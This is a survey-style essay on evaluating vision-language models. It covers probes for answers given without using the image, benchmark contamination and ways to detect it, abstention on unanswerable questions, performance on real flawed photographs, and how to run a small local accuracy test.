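In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of guessing inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They compared each model's answers with and without the image. If the answer was the same and the wording very similar, they labeled the answer a mirage. If the model responded that it couldn't answer without the image, they labeled its answer with the image as genuine. They also reworded each question four times to find pairs in which nearly the same question about the same image produced one answer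 of each kind.

They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). In their main tests on such pairs, a basic probe was right 57 to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using the difference between the activations with and without the image raised accuracy to between 71% and 97%. This increase is less impressive because the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the image.

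The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where nearly all the mirage questions seemed to need the image. On MedXpertQA, only about half did. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers directly from the text and another in which it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would help only with the first kind. But they call this a hypothesis, and one of their checks doesn't support it. Training separate probes for questions that need the image and questions that don't didn't improve accuracy.

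The labels are also uncertain. A model that outputs "white" both with and without a photo of a plane may not have used the photo, or it may have correctly identified the color from it. Changing the plane's color in the photo would separate the two cases, because a model that uses the photo should change its answer.

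## Test material in training data

A model can also answer correctly because its training data included the benchmark's images, questions or answers, a problem called contamination. A text-only test can miss contamination because a model may produce a memorized answer only when given the matching image.

### Images, text and complete items

Training on a test image alone is the mildest form of contamination. Seeing a street photograph in training does not teach a model the phone number on one of its signs, so the model still has to read the sign to answer a new question about the number. Captions and labels matter more because they can contain the answers, as when a caption mentions a red van and a later question asks for the van's color.

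Question-and-answer text can leak into training data without its image, for example when a language model trains on a web page that contains a benchmark's question file. How much this helps the model answer depends on the question's wording. "What color is the van?" fits thousands of pictures with different answers, so remembering one answer helps little. A question that asks for the phone number of the HOP INN identifies a single item, so a model could recall the number without the image.

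Training on complete test items, with image, question and answer together, can inflate a model's score on any kind of question, because the image distinguishes questions that have the same wording. The gain is limited to the leaked items, so the model may do no better on new photographs.

### Shuffled options and reworded captions

Outsiders cannot search a company's private training data, so researchers look for signs of memorization in a model's answers. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, MM-Detect, in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*.

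For multiple-choice questions, the model first answers the original items. MM-Detect then shuffles the options so that the correct one always has a different letter, and the model answers again. The measure is

Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it.

A model that has memorized "B" for a question should lose points. For captions, MM-Detect translates the text into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. It then hides key words in both versions, and the model fills them in, given the picture. A model that has memorized the caption should do better on the original wording.

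Song and colleagues tested twelve models on five benchmarks, using both the training and test questions of one of them, ScienceQA.

| Questions | Models whose accuracy fell | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, training set | 6 of 12 | 5.3 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| ScienceQA, test set | 5 of 12 | 2.4 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MMStar | 3 of 12 | 1.2 points (fuyu-8b) |
| COCO captions | 9 of 12 | 3.7 points (GPT-4o) |
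| NoCaps captions | 8 of 12 | 5.1 points (idefics2-8b) |
| Vintage captions | 6 of 12 | 5.7 points (Phi-3-vision) |

They conclude that contamination is significant, particularly in proprietary models and older benchmarks, but the evidence is mixed. Two of the three largest falls in captioning scores were on Vintage, which they had chosen because it was recent. They also count a fall of 0.2 points on multiple-choice questions as minor leakage, though on the ScienceQA test set that is about three of 1,340 questions. From their figures, the margin of error for Claude's fall is about 2.2 points on the training set and 2.5 on the test set, so only the fall on the training set is clearly more than chance.

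Shuffling can also change a score for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a preference for certain letters. Yi-VL-6B gained 5.2 points on MMStar after the options were shuffled. The method's second measure, the share of items that a model gets right before the change and wrong after it, is even harder to interpret. A model that guesses at random among four options would do this on about 19% of items (0.25 × 0.75). Fuyu-8b had the highest share on MMStar, 17.7%, and the lowest accuracy of all the models.

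To check the method, Song and colleagues added the ScienceQA test questions to the training data of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its accuracy rose by 9.0 points on average. With the answer options shuffled, it still scored 5.9 points higher than a clean model, so shuffling removed only about a third of the gain. Some of the remaining gain may be real learning, since adding 2,000 ScienceQA training questions instead raised the test score by 2.9 points. But a model can also memorize the text of the right option, and then moving it to another letter makes no difference.

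A stable score after shuffling is weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on a benchmark. *RealBench* (2025), a Chinese benchmark of questions about several images, overstates its evidence when it concludes from stable scores that none of the models it tested had trained on its dataset.

### Similar images and actual copies

Researchers who have access to a training set can search it for test material. In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) with three public training sets. They used CLIP, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers so that related images get similar lists. They counted a test image as contaminated if its similarity to any training image was above 0.9. They then used GPT-4 to check whether the test question could be answered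 from the training image's caption.

The highest rates for any combination of benchmark and training set were 84.46% for images and 33.13% for images with text. Neither rate estimates how many complete items had leaked, because CLIP similarity largely reflects what a picture shows, and two different photographs of a similar scene can pass the threshold. The second rate is more informative because it requires the caption to reveal the answer. That rate would probably be much lower for large photographs with tiny targets, since few captions mention details as small as a license plate in the corner.

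Later studies use stricter comparisons. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) searched four open training collections for images from 66 benchmarks, using a model trained to recognize copies and a similarity threshold of 0.95. They then retrained a small model on each collection without the matches.

| Training collection | Images | Share flagged | Images flagged (approx.) | Fall in average score after removal |
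|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 | 1.6 points |

These percentages are shares of the training images, while Yang and colleagues' rates are shares of the test images, so the two can't be compared. FineVision has the lowest share but the most flagged images, and its public release still contains them. The drops in score suggest that leaks of this size affect scores, though some of the drop may come from removing useful training examples. A control run that removed equally relevant images with no match in any benchmark would separate the two effects.

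The copy detector can flag different images as copies and miss real copies. Wiedmann and colleagues show charts with the same template but different numbers that score just above the threshold, and matching hand drawings that score just below it.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, give a more extreme example. They compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from published papers. In SLAKE, a benchmark that includes many X-rays and scans, one image model flagged 19.8% of the test images as possible matches and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. They inspected the 20 images flagged by the stricter model and found that at most one was a possible copy. The others matched figures that showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of a different patient.

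*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes a training document only if both its image and its text match a test item. The text score is the share of the test item's short word sequences that also occur in the training document:

text match = shared sequences / sequences in the test item.

The usual threshold is 80%. For example, the question "What color is the van parked beside the gate?" and its answer, "red", have ten words in total, which form seven sequences of four words. If another frame from the same camera shows a white van and comes with the same question and the answer "white", six of the seven sequences match, or 86%. The filter would remove that document if the images were also similar enough, although it doesn't contain the right answer to the test question. Its designers accept such false alarms because they consider a missed leak worse.

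A filter that checked a training collection against 62 benchmarks removed 0.19% of its documents. For most benchmarks about scenes and spatial relations, the text was too generic to be useful, so the filter used only the image, with a threshold of at least 0.995. The filter can't find test questions that the underlying language model was trained on before its training on images.

### Detectors on models with known exposure

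Contamination detectors are easier to judge on models whose exposure to the test items is known. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two open models on test items and tried several existing detectors on those models. They also developed a new detector that changes the image so that a different option becomes correct. In one example, a speed limit sign changes from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign should still answer correctly, but one that has memorized the old answer should fail.

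| Model | Training on the MMStar test | Original items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | one pass | 52.5% | 44.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | one pass | 78.4% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | three passes | 96.0% | 63.6% |

The clean models scored higher on the altered items because those items were easier, often with a larger or clearer target. The contaminated models scored lower on them despite this, which is strong evidence of memorization. A weaker leak could still go undetected if the easier images offset the drop in score.

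Changing only the order of the options worked much less well for detecting contamination. When models had to answer correctly in every rotation of the options to get credit, the clean LLaVA model lost 11.7 points, while the version that had trained on the test three times gained 1.2. Treating a large drop as a sign of contamination would therefore have flagged the clean model instead of the contaminated one.

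Training a model on a benchmark's questions doesn't always raise its score, especially if the model sees them only once. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into a training set of 665,000 examples and trained LLaVA on it for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the leaked questions, compared with 52.1% for a version trained without them.

Other detectors use a model's probabilities. If a model has trained on a benchmark file, it may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a random order. Xu and colleagues used this test on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a medical benchmark. The test gave a signal for all five medical and general models but not for BLIP-2, an older model that is very unlikely to have seen the benchmark, so leaked text is a plausible explanation. But on PathVQA, BLIP-2 showed the same signal as a suspected model, apparently because the file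 groups questions by their source slide. Two other detectors failed the same kind of control.

*MMBench-Live*, a refreshed version of MMBench, provides a similar control, perhaps unintentionally. The paper reports how much more confident Qwen2.5-VL was about original questions than about paraphrases of them. The difference was 0.0118 on the old benchmark and 0.0060 on the new one, and the paper takes the smaller difference as a sign of weaker memorization. But Qwen2.5-VL came out before the new questions existed, so the 0.0060 must have another cause, perhaps awkward paraphrases. The same cause could explain about half of the difference on the old benchmark.

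### Exposure in MME-RealWorld

In 2024, MME-RealWorld was fairly well protected against leaks of complete items. Many of its images had been public for years, but people had written most of the questions only recently. The driving domain was less safe because its answers relied on labels from the source datasets. FineVision includes 161,030 question-and-answer turns from one of those datasets, DriveLM. If some of these turns concern the same frames as the benchmark, a model trained on FineVision may already have learned the relevant facts about those scenes.

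Since then, anyone has been able to download the benchmark's images, questions and answers. A model released in 2026 may have trained on complete items, so better perception may not be the only reason scores have risen since 2024. No study seems to have tested current models for memorized items from MME-RealWorld, V\*Bench or HR-Bench.

There is only weak evidence against wholesale memorization. In Dang and colleagues' text-only test of the remote sensing questions, every model scored far below what a model that had memorized the question file could score, and the best of them, Llama3-8B, is older than the benchmark. But a model might still recall some answers only when it sees the image. Vohra and Xu's gains with tiles are more reassuring, since enlarging part of a photo should help little if the model already remembers the answer.

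Some researchers now train on these benchmarks openly. *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (2026) presents RESEE, a dataset of recorded image searches. It draws on 1,422 images from MME-RealWorld, 193 from HR-Bench and 190 from V\*Bench, which is nearly all of that benchmark. The dataset has separate training and evaluation parts, and its creators removed 397 training records because their images nearly matched images in the evaluation part. Comparisons within RESEE can therefore be fair, but if a model trained on it is then tested on all of V\*Bench, its score will partly reflect training on the test images.

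More often, training sets share a source with the benchmarks. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) uses 13,000 training questions about images from collections such as VisDrone and SA-1B, then tests on all three benchmarks. Some of MME-RealWorld's monitoring images come from VisDrone, and V\*Bench's photos come from SA-1B. The training and test images don't necessarily overlap, however. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) takes 300 training images from DIV8K, the source of part of HR-Bench, but excludes the images that HR-Bench uses.

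Such a model can still learn a collection's typical scenes and cameras. In pathology, *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes training and test sets that share no patients, but every hospital or other site in the test set also appears in the training set. Removing duplicate patients doesn't remove this overlap. Driving and drone images may have a similar problem, because two frames from one recording can show the same street without being copies.

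*Visual Parallel Search* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how much overlap between training data and test images affects results on high-resolution benchmarks. It checked nine sources of training data for exact and near copies of test images and found none from HR-Bench. Excluding the overlaps it did find changed accuracy by at most 0.28 points in 25 evaluations. This is good evidence about the added training data, but it doesn't cover the data the original model was already trained on.

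### New photographs, private sets and altered items

Newly taken photographs are the most reliable safeguard against contamination, because neither the images nor their labels can be in older training data. *SenseNova-MARS* (2025) comes close to this with HR-MMSearch, a set of 305 images in 4K resolution from events in 2025. People wrote the questions, mostly about objects or text that fill less than 5% of the picture. The protection ends once models train on images from 2025. With 305 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. Expanding HR-MMSearch to the size of MME-RealWorld would require most of the labor that went into that benchmark.

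A private test set can stay useful longer than a public one, and it could reveal leaks in the public set if people wrote both under the same rules. By the usual sample-size formula, about 800 private items would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap from the English version of MME-RealWorld. The gap alone wouldn't prove memorization, since models also scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet, and new questions may be harder. A 10-point drop for one model would be more suspicious if similar models dropped only 2 points.

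The main drawback of keeping a test set private is that outsiders can't check it. Mingtian Zhang could correct a document benchmark only because its questions and answers were available. With a private set, users have to trust that the owner has found the errors in the answer key, balanced the answer options and treated every company equally. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to its provider, who could keep them. One compromise is to publish the images and questions but withhold the answers, though this still limits other researchers. Song and colleagues had to use the validation sets of two caption benchmarks because the test answers weren't public.

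Altering existing items takes less work than taking new photographs, but if the change leaves the original answer correct, a model that still recognizes the item can repeat a memorized answer. Yang and colleagues always keep the original answer correct when they add or remove objects, extend the picture beyond its edges, or rephrase the question. Extending the picture also makes the object in question smaller if the service resizes the result, so a lower score may reflect lost detail.

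Park and colleagues avoid the first problem by changing the answer, but image generators still struggle with small text and complex shapes. After discarding faulty results, Park and colleagues kept 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and about a third of MMStar's. They would probably have to discard a larger share of the items with signs and license plates in MME-RealWorld. Li and Peng's edits to V\*Bench images for DiCoBench suggest that small local changes are possible if people check each one.

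A benchmark can replace its questions regularly in dated releases, so that testers can use questions newer than the model. *MMBench-Live* collects recent images from the web, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash write questions about them. Other programs check each answer by running a series of steps on the image, such as detecting objects or reading text. An update of about 5,900 questions costs around $30 and takes one to two hours. *MMBench-Live* estimates that writing as many by hand would cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars and take one or two months.

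In their manual checks, 96.06% of the answers were correct, which would leave about 230 wrong ones in each release. The items are also fairly easy. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored close to the guessing rate on MME-RealWorld, got 74.8% of them right. The low price is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to refresh a test of tiny details. Six models ranked similarly on the old and new versions (rank correlation 0.83), but results for individual skills matched less well (0.43).

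A high-resolution benchmark could combine these defenses by keeping a few hundred new items private for a year, then publishing them with their answers when the next set is ready. Outsiders could then check the answer key, though only after people had relied on the scores.

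## From benchmark scores to real-world images

Even without leaks, MME-RealWorld tests models under better conditions than most users can provide. Zhang and colleagues chose images free of glare and noise so that annotators wouldn't have to answer from vague or low-quality ones, and people can find nearly every answer in the picture. This helps keep the answer key accurate, but it excludes the photographs on which a model is most likely to mislead someone. The questions also come with a list of possible answers, which most users don't supply.

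Other differences make the test harder than ordinary use. Each driving item shows a single frame, while a car's camera records a sequence that shows which vehicles are moving. Someone who photographs a parcel label usually fills much of the picture with it and can take another photo if the first one fails. The benchmark's driving scenes also cover different kinds of weather, and its monitoring images include both day and night, so it isn't limited to easy conditions. A score could therefore overstate or understate how well a model will do, depending on the use.

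### What people ask about their images

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) studied 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which people uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot. A language model summarized each conversation and labeled the abilities it required. About 74% required more than one ability. The most common pair, in 8.4% of conversations, was applying knowledge and writing text, for example to turn a document into a research summary.

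They then compared these requests with 866 tasks from published benchmarks, using the ratio

coverage = share of benchmark tasks / share of conversations.

Tasks that combine recognition and reasoning made up 25.2% of the benchmark tasks but only 8.1% of the conversations, a benchmark-to-conversation ratio of 3.1. The ratio was 0.22 for tasks that combine knowledge and writing, and 0.09 for recognizing something in an image and writing code from it. MME-RealWorld tests the kind of task that benchmarks cover well, in which an image leads to one fixed answer.

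The study can't show how sharp or large users' images are, because the researchers worked from summaries and never saw the images. It also excluded business accounts. Annotators checked 200 conversations and judged that only 30% needed an image and that in the rest, users could have typed the content instead. Many of the images in that second group were probably screenshots of code or tables, which a model still has to read but which rarely require it to find a tiny object.

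### Questions the image can't answer

A photograph may not contain the answer because something blocks the view, because the object is outside the frame, or because the fact isn't visible at all. *VB* (2026) lists these three reasons. The right response is then to abstain, and a model's overall success depends on how often such questions come up:

success = (1 − u) × a + u × r,

where u is the share of unanswerable questions, a is the accuracy on answerable ones, and r is the share of unanswerable ones on which the model abstains. As an illustration, take a model with a = 80% and r = 30%. If 5% of the questions are unanswerable, it succeeds on

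0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 77.5%

of them. If 40% are unanswerable, it succeeds on

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 60%.

The model's perception is the same in both cases, but in the second case it invents an answer to an unanswerable question in 28 of every 100 replies and makes an ordinary mistake in 12.

MME-RealWorld allows at most 5% of its questions to have no answer in the image. In a diary study of blind and low-vision people by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 77 of 626 questions, or 12%, had no answer in the photo. The share is much higher for some tasks. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, cite an earlier count in which only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packages were legible.

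The abstention rate of 30% is also realistic for some models. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows how the scene ends, while in the other a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early. The benchmark also includes questions that are unanswerable because of their wording. The last two columns below apply the formula to its results.

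| Model | Right on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Success if 5% are unanswerable | Success if 40% are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 69.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 69.3% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told it may say "I don't know" | 72% | 83% | 72.6% | 76.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the weakest of the three models on answerable questions, but under the same instructions it outperforms the other two once about a third of the questions are unanswerable. A ranking from a benchmark with few unanswerable questions may therefore be wrong for someone whose photos often lack the answer. Adding one instruction made a bigger difference than the choice of model, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's needless abstentions only from 1.5% to 4.2%.

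In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) found that instructions had an even larger effect when models were tested on ordinary photographs. When they simply asked the question, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models on 16.3%. When they instead asked whether the question was answerable, the open models correctly rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%, but the closed models also wrongly rejected almost a third of the answerable ones. The abstention rates under the first prompt were low partly because He and Chen had removed questions whose wording gave away whether an answer existed.

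Models do much better on some material. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a test on scientific figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 for resisting unanswerable questions and 0.88 for resisting questions about missing elements. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 and 0.77. Evidently, a model has no single abstention rate that a user could look up. MME-RealWorld results are a poor substitute, because the 2024 models chose its abstention option too often, whereas models given open questions without such an option often abstain too rarely.

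Tuning a system for answerable questions can make it worse at handling questions with a false premise. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) describes revised versions of a visual question-answering system that improved on questions with an answer in the image but lost 7.3 to 8.2 points on false-premise questions. The gains and losses canceled out, so the total score did not reflect the change.

### Photographs with real flaws

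Garg and colleagues measured how poor photo quality affects models' ability to identify products. They took 1,859 pictures of household products from VizWiz, a collection of photographs by blind people, and asked four models to identify the product, brand and variety. Researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. They kept a picture only if people could still tell what the product was, so every failure below involves a product that a sighted person could identify.

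| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 seems to have almost solved the task on clean photos, but it fails on a quarter of flawed ones. The two groups show different products, so the flaws may not explain the whole gap, but accuracy was also lower on photos with several flaws than on photos with one. Among the VizWiz pictures the team selected from, about twice as many had a clear flaw as had none.

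The models' ranking only partly held up. GPT-4.1 stayed ahead of Gemini, but Llama and Molmo, which were five photos apart on clean pictures, were 8 points apart on flawed ones, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Molmo had particular trouble with rotation, which a benchmark of upright pictures would not have shown. On the 55 photos whose only flaw was that the product was sideways or upside down, Molmo got 19 right and Llama got 39.

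Researchers more often damage good pictures with software, which is cheaper and lets them compare the same image with and without the flaw. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), for example, adds artificial noise, blur, snow and fog. Such damage can have surprisingly little effect. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a model's accuracy on GQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, fell from 59.3% with mild blur to 55.3% with the strongest blur. With overexposure, it rose from 56.8% at the mildest level to 60.5% at the strongest. Artificial blur leaves the object in the middle of a well-composed picture, while a real photo may be blurred, tilted and missing half of the label at once. *Robust-R1* (2025) tries to get closer to real conditions by imitating damage from four stages in the production of an image, and reports that models still perform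 poorly when the damage is severe.

The diary study also covers the questions people actually wanted answered. Twenty blind or low-vision participants used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024 and made 551 entries. The app first described each photo in one sentence, and about 92% of those descriptions contained no invented details. It did worse on the participants' own questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer 10.8%. When a question concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the replies contained at least one invented detail, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

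GPT-4o is an old model now, and the participants were experienced users who knew that researchers would read their conversations. Still, GPT-4o looked excellent when it could choose what to mention in a photo, but unreliable on the same photos when it had to supply the detail someone needed. The participants often couldn't tell when its replies were unreliable. They rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and low ratings mostly came from people who could check the reply right away, such as one who received the wrong airplane seat number.

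### Fixed cameras at work

*VANTAGE-Bench*, a recent post on Clemson University's engineering college news site, CECAS News and Notes, presents a benchmark of footage from fixed cameras in warehouses, transportation and public spaces. Trained annotators made most of its 35,027 annotations, and a second expert reviewed all the initial ones. One open model scored nearly 30 points lower at verifying events in the benchmark, such as someone following another person through an entrance, than it did on MLVU, a benchmark of more ordinary videos. It scored about 24 points lower at pointing to a location than it did on BLINK, a general test of visual perception.

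Clemson attributes the drop to high, wide-angle views that differ from the edited, people-centered footage in training data. That is plausible, but the tasks and scoring also differ, and the comparison covers only one unnamed model. A fairer test would ask a model the same question, in the same format, about both kinds of footage. Results on *Roboflow100-VL*, a collection of 100 datasets for locating objects, are consistent with Clemson's explanation. Models that find cars and pedestrians well have trouble with unfamiliar objects and unusual types of image.

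None of these studies compares models' ranks on a high-resolution benchmark with their success in real use, and no such study seems to exist for MME-RealWorld, V\*Bench or HR-Bench. Such a study would need to test several models with the same real users or in the same workplace, and record which replies turned out to be right. Garg and colleagues come closest. They tested four models on real photographs, but they compared clean photos with flawed ones and did not test the models on a high-resolution benchmark.

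### GPT-5.6 on Roboflow's tests

A new model can also improve at one visual skill and get worse at another. Roboflow, a company that sells vision software, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. In *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, Skalski (2026) reports that the detection score rose from 13.8 with GPT-5.5 to 46.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Detection requires a model to draw a labeled box around each object. A box counts here if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, and the score reflects both missed objects and false boxes. Counting improved too, from 64.9% to 73.0%.

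Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 at extracting a single piece of text, such as the date on an invoice (82.5% against 87.6%), according to a Chinese trade report on the same tests, *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍* (钟, 2026). Sol could read the size printed on the curved side of a dirty tire but not the expiry date on a pack of pills, where the text was small, vertical, faint and partly hidden by glare. A buyer who looked only at the detection result would have expected Sol to be better at extracting text too.

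Skalski reports that asking GPT-5.6 for box coordinates in the wrong format lowered its score by about 15 points on the same images. Skalski's post also notes that OpenAI confirmed Sol becomes less stable on images of around 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially when it reasons only briefly. Skalski suggests shrinking or cropping such images first, but only cropping preserves the detail of a tiny target.

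The July results have not proved to be very reliable measurements. Roboflow has since released a fuller version of the benchmark, and its page *GPT-5.5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) shows a different pattern.

| Skill | GPT-5.5, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5, November | GPT-5.6 Sol, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 13.8 | 46.2 | 43.6 | 68.4 |
| Counting | 64.9% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 74.3% |
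| Extracting one value | 87.6% | 82.5% | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| Transcribing all text | 91.2% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| Reasoning | not given | not given | 70.6% | 66.0% |

GPT-5.5's detection score tripled between the two versions, presumably because the images, prompts or scoring changed rather than the model. Sol no longer trails GPT-5.5 in extraction, though both models' extraction scores fell by about half. Sol now trails only in reasoning, and only at low effort. With more time to reason, the two models are half a point apart. Sol's improvement in detection is large in both versions and is probably real. Its earlier loss in extraction may have been specific to the July questions.

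Newer models outperform both. In a snapshot of November 19, Roboflow (2026) ranks GPT-5.6 Sol 27th of 73 models with an average of 72.4%, compared with 90.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Gemini 4 Neon reaches 92.3% on Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026). Locating objects precisely is still harder. In Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra scores 84.7 when a 50% overlap with the correct box counts as a match, but 63.6 when the score also averages in stricter overlap requirements.

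A model's average score can also stay the same while it improves at some skills and gets worse at others. In an earlier Roboflow test with 67 prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, both scored 70%. Roboflow (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 did better on object understanding (93% against 71%) but worse elsewhere. It answered 2 of 10 counting questions correctly. With so few questions, its true counting accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%, so the result suggests a weakness but doesn't measure its size.

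### Rare errors with high costs

Average accuracy counts a misread cereal flavor and a misread medicine dose equally. A better measure for a user would weight each error by the harm it is expected to cause and add up the results. Suppose a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, and two models each answer 1,000 questions.

| Model | Ordinary errors | Wrong doses | Accuracy | Total cost |
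|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 96% | 30 + 10 × 100 = 1,030 |
| B | 59 | 1 | 94% | 59 + 1 × 100 = 159 |

Model A is more accurate but costs more than six times as much. The factor of 100 is invented, and people will disagree about it in practice, but any factor above about 3 makes Model B the better choice here.

A wrong answer is also worse than an abstention if the user would act on it. A user who is wrongly told "200 mg" has no reason to take another photo or ask a neighbor, as they could if told that the label is unreadable.

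Rare errors are easy to miss in testing. If a model misreads 1% of doses, a test with 100 doses has a 37% chance of containing no misreadings (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a test with 300 doses has a 5% chance. Passing a few dozen examples doesn't show that a dangerous error is rare enough to ignore. A general benchmark with thousands of items doesn't help either if only a handful concern doses.

### A small local test

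Roboflow's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra, and Luna)* advises customers that only results on their own data can show whether a model will work for them. Roboflow has an interest in giving this advice because it offers a tool for such comparisons, but its own unstable July figures support it.

A warehouse that wants a model to read expiry dates, for example, could draw 250 photographs at random from the past month, including any blurred ones. It could use 50 to adjust the prompt and image size, and test the model on the other 200. Two people should independently write down each date, preferably from the package itself, because a date that nobody can read in the photo may be clear on the package. They should mark the photos that don't show the date, but keep them in the test.

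The model should receive the photos as it would in daily work, with the same app, resizing and instructions. The staff then count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with separate totals for readable and unreadable photos. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error with 200 photos is about 5.5 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to tell a model that works from one that doesn't, but not to separate two good models with similar scores.

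Comparing two models photo by photo reduces the margin of error slightly. If only the first model is right on 24 of 200 photos and only the second is right on 10, the first leads by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. A smaller lead would be a reason to choose the cheaper model or collect more photos.

If some products matter more than others, the staff can add extra photos of those and correct for it afterward. Suppose that medicines make up 5% of the stock, and that a model reads 70% of medicine dates and 84% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is then

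0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 84% = 83.3%,

however many medicine photos were in the test. The 70% is the more important number for deciding whether a person should check the medicines.

Such a test goes out of date when the provider changes the model or the warehouse changes its cameras, but repeating it takes little work once the answers exist. The 50 practice photos should stay separate from the test photos each time. Otherwise the staff will fit the prompt to the test, and the score will rise without the model doing any better on new photos.

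### The case for a common benchmark

Local tests can't replace shared benchmarks. Two companies that test different models on different photos can't compare their results, and few users have time to try 70 models. Running an existing benchmark takes far less work than writing one, and everyone can use the same questions. Yin and colleagues found that WorldBench agrees closely with other benchmarks, which suggests that a model that does well on one broad test will usually do well on another.

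That agreement depends heavily on including both strong and weak models. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 45 models on a set of document tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after correcting for each model's general ability. A model's general ability therefore helps to predict its result on a new task, but knowing that it is unusually good at one task for its general ability hardly improves the prediction. In *SO-Bench* (2025), models' accuracy in filling in specific fields from an image correlated at only about 0.5 with their scores on tests of reading text.

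A user can therefore reasonably use a common benchmark to narrow 70 models to three or four, then choose among those using local photos. Common tests are also useful for finding weaknesses that users can work around. Upright test photos would not have revealed Molmo's trouble with rotated packages, but users who know about it can rotate their pictures upright before sending them.
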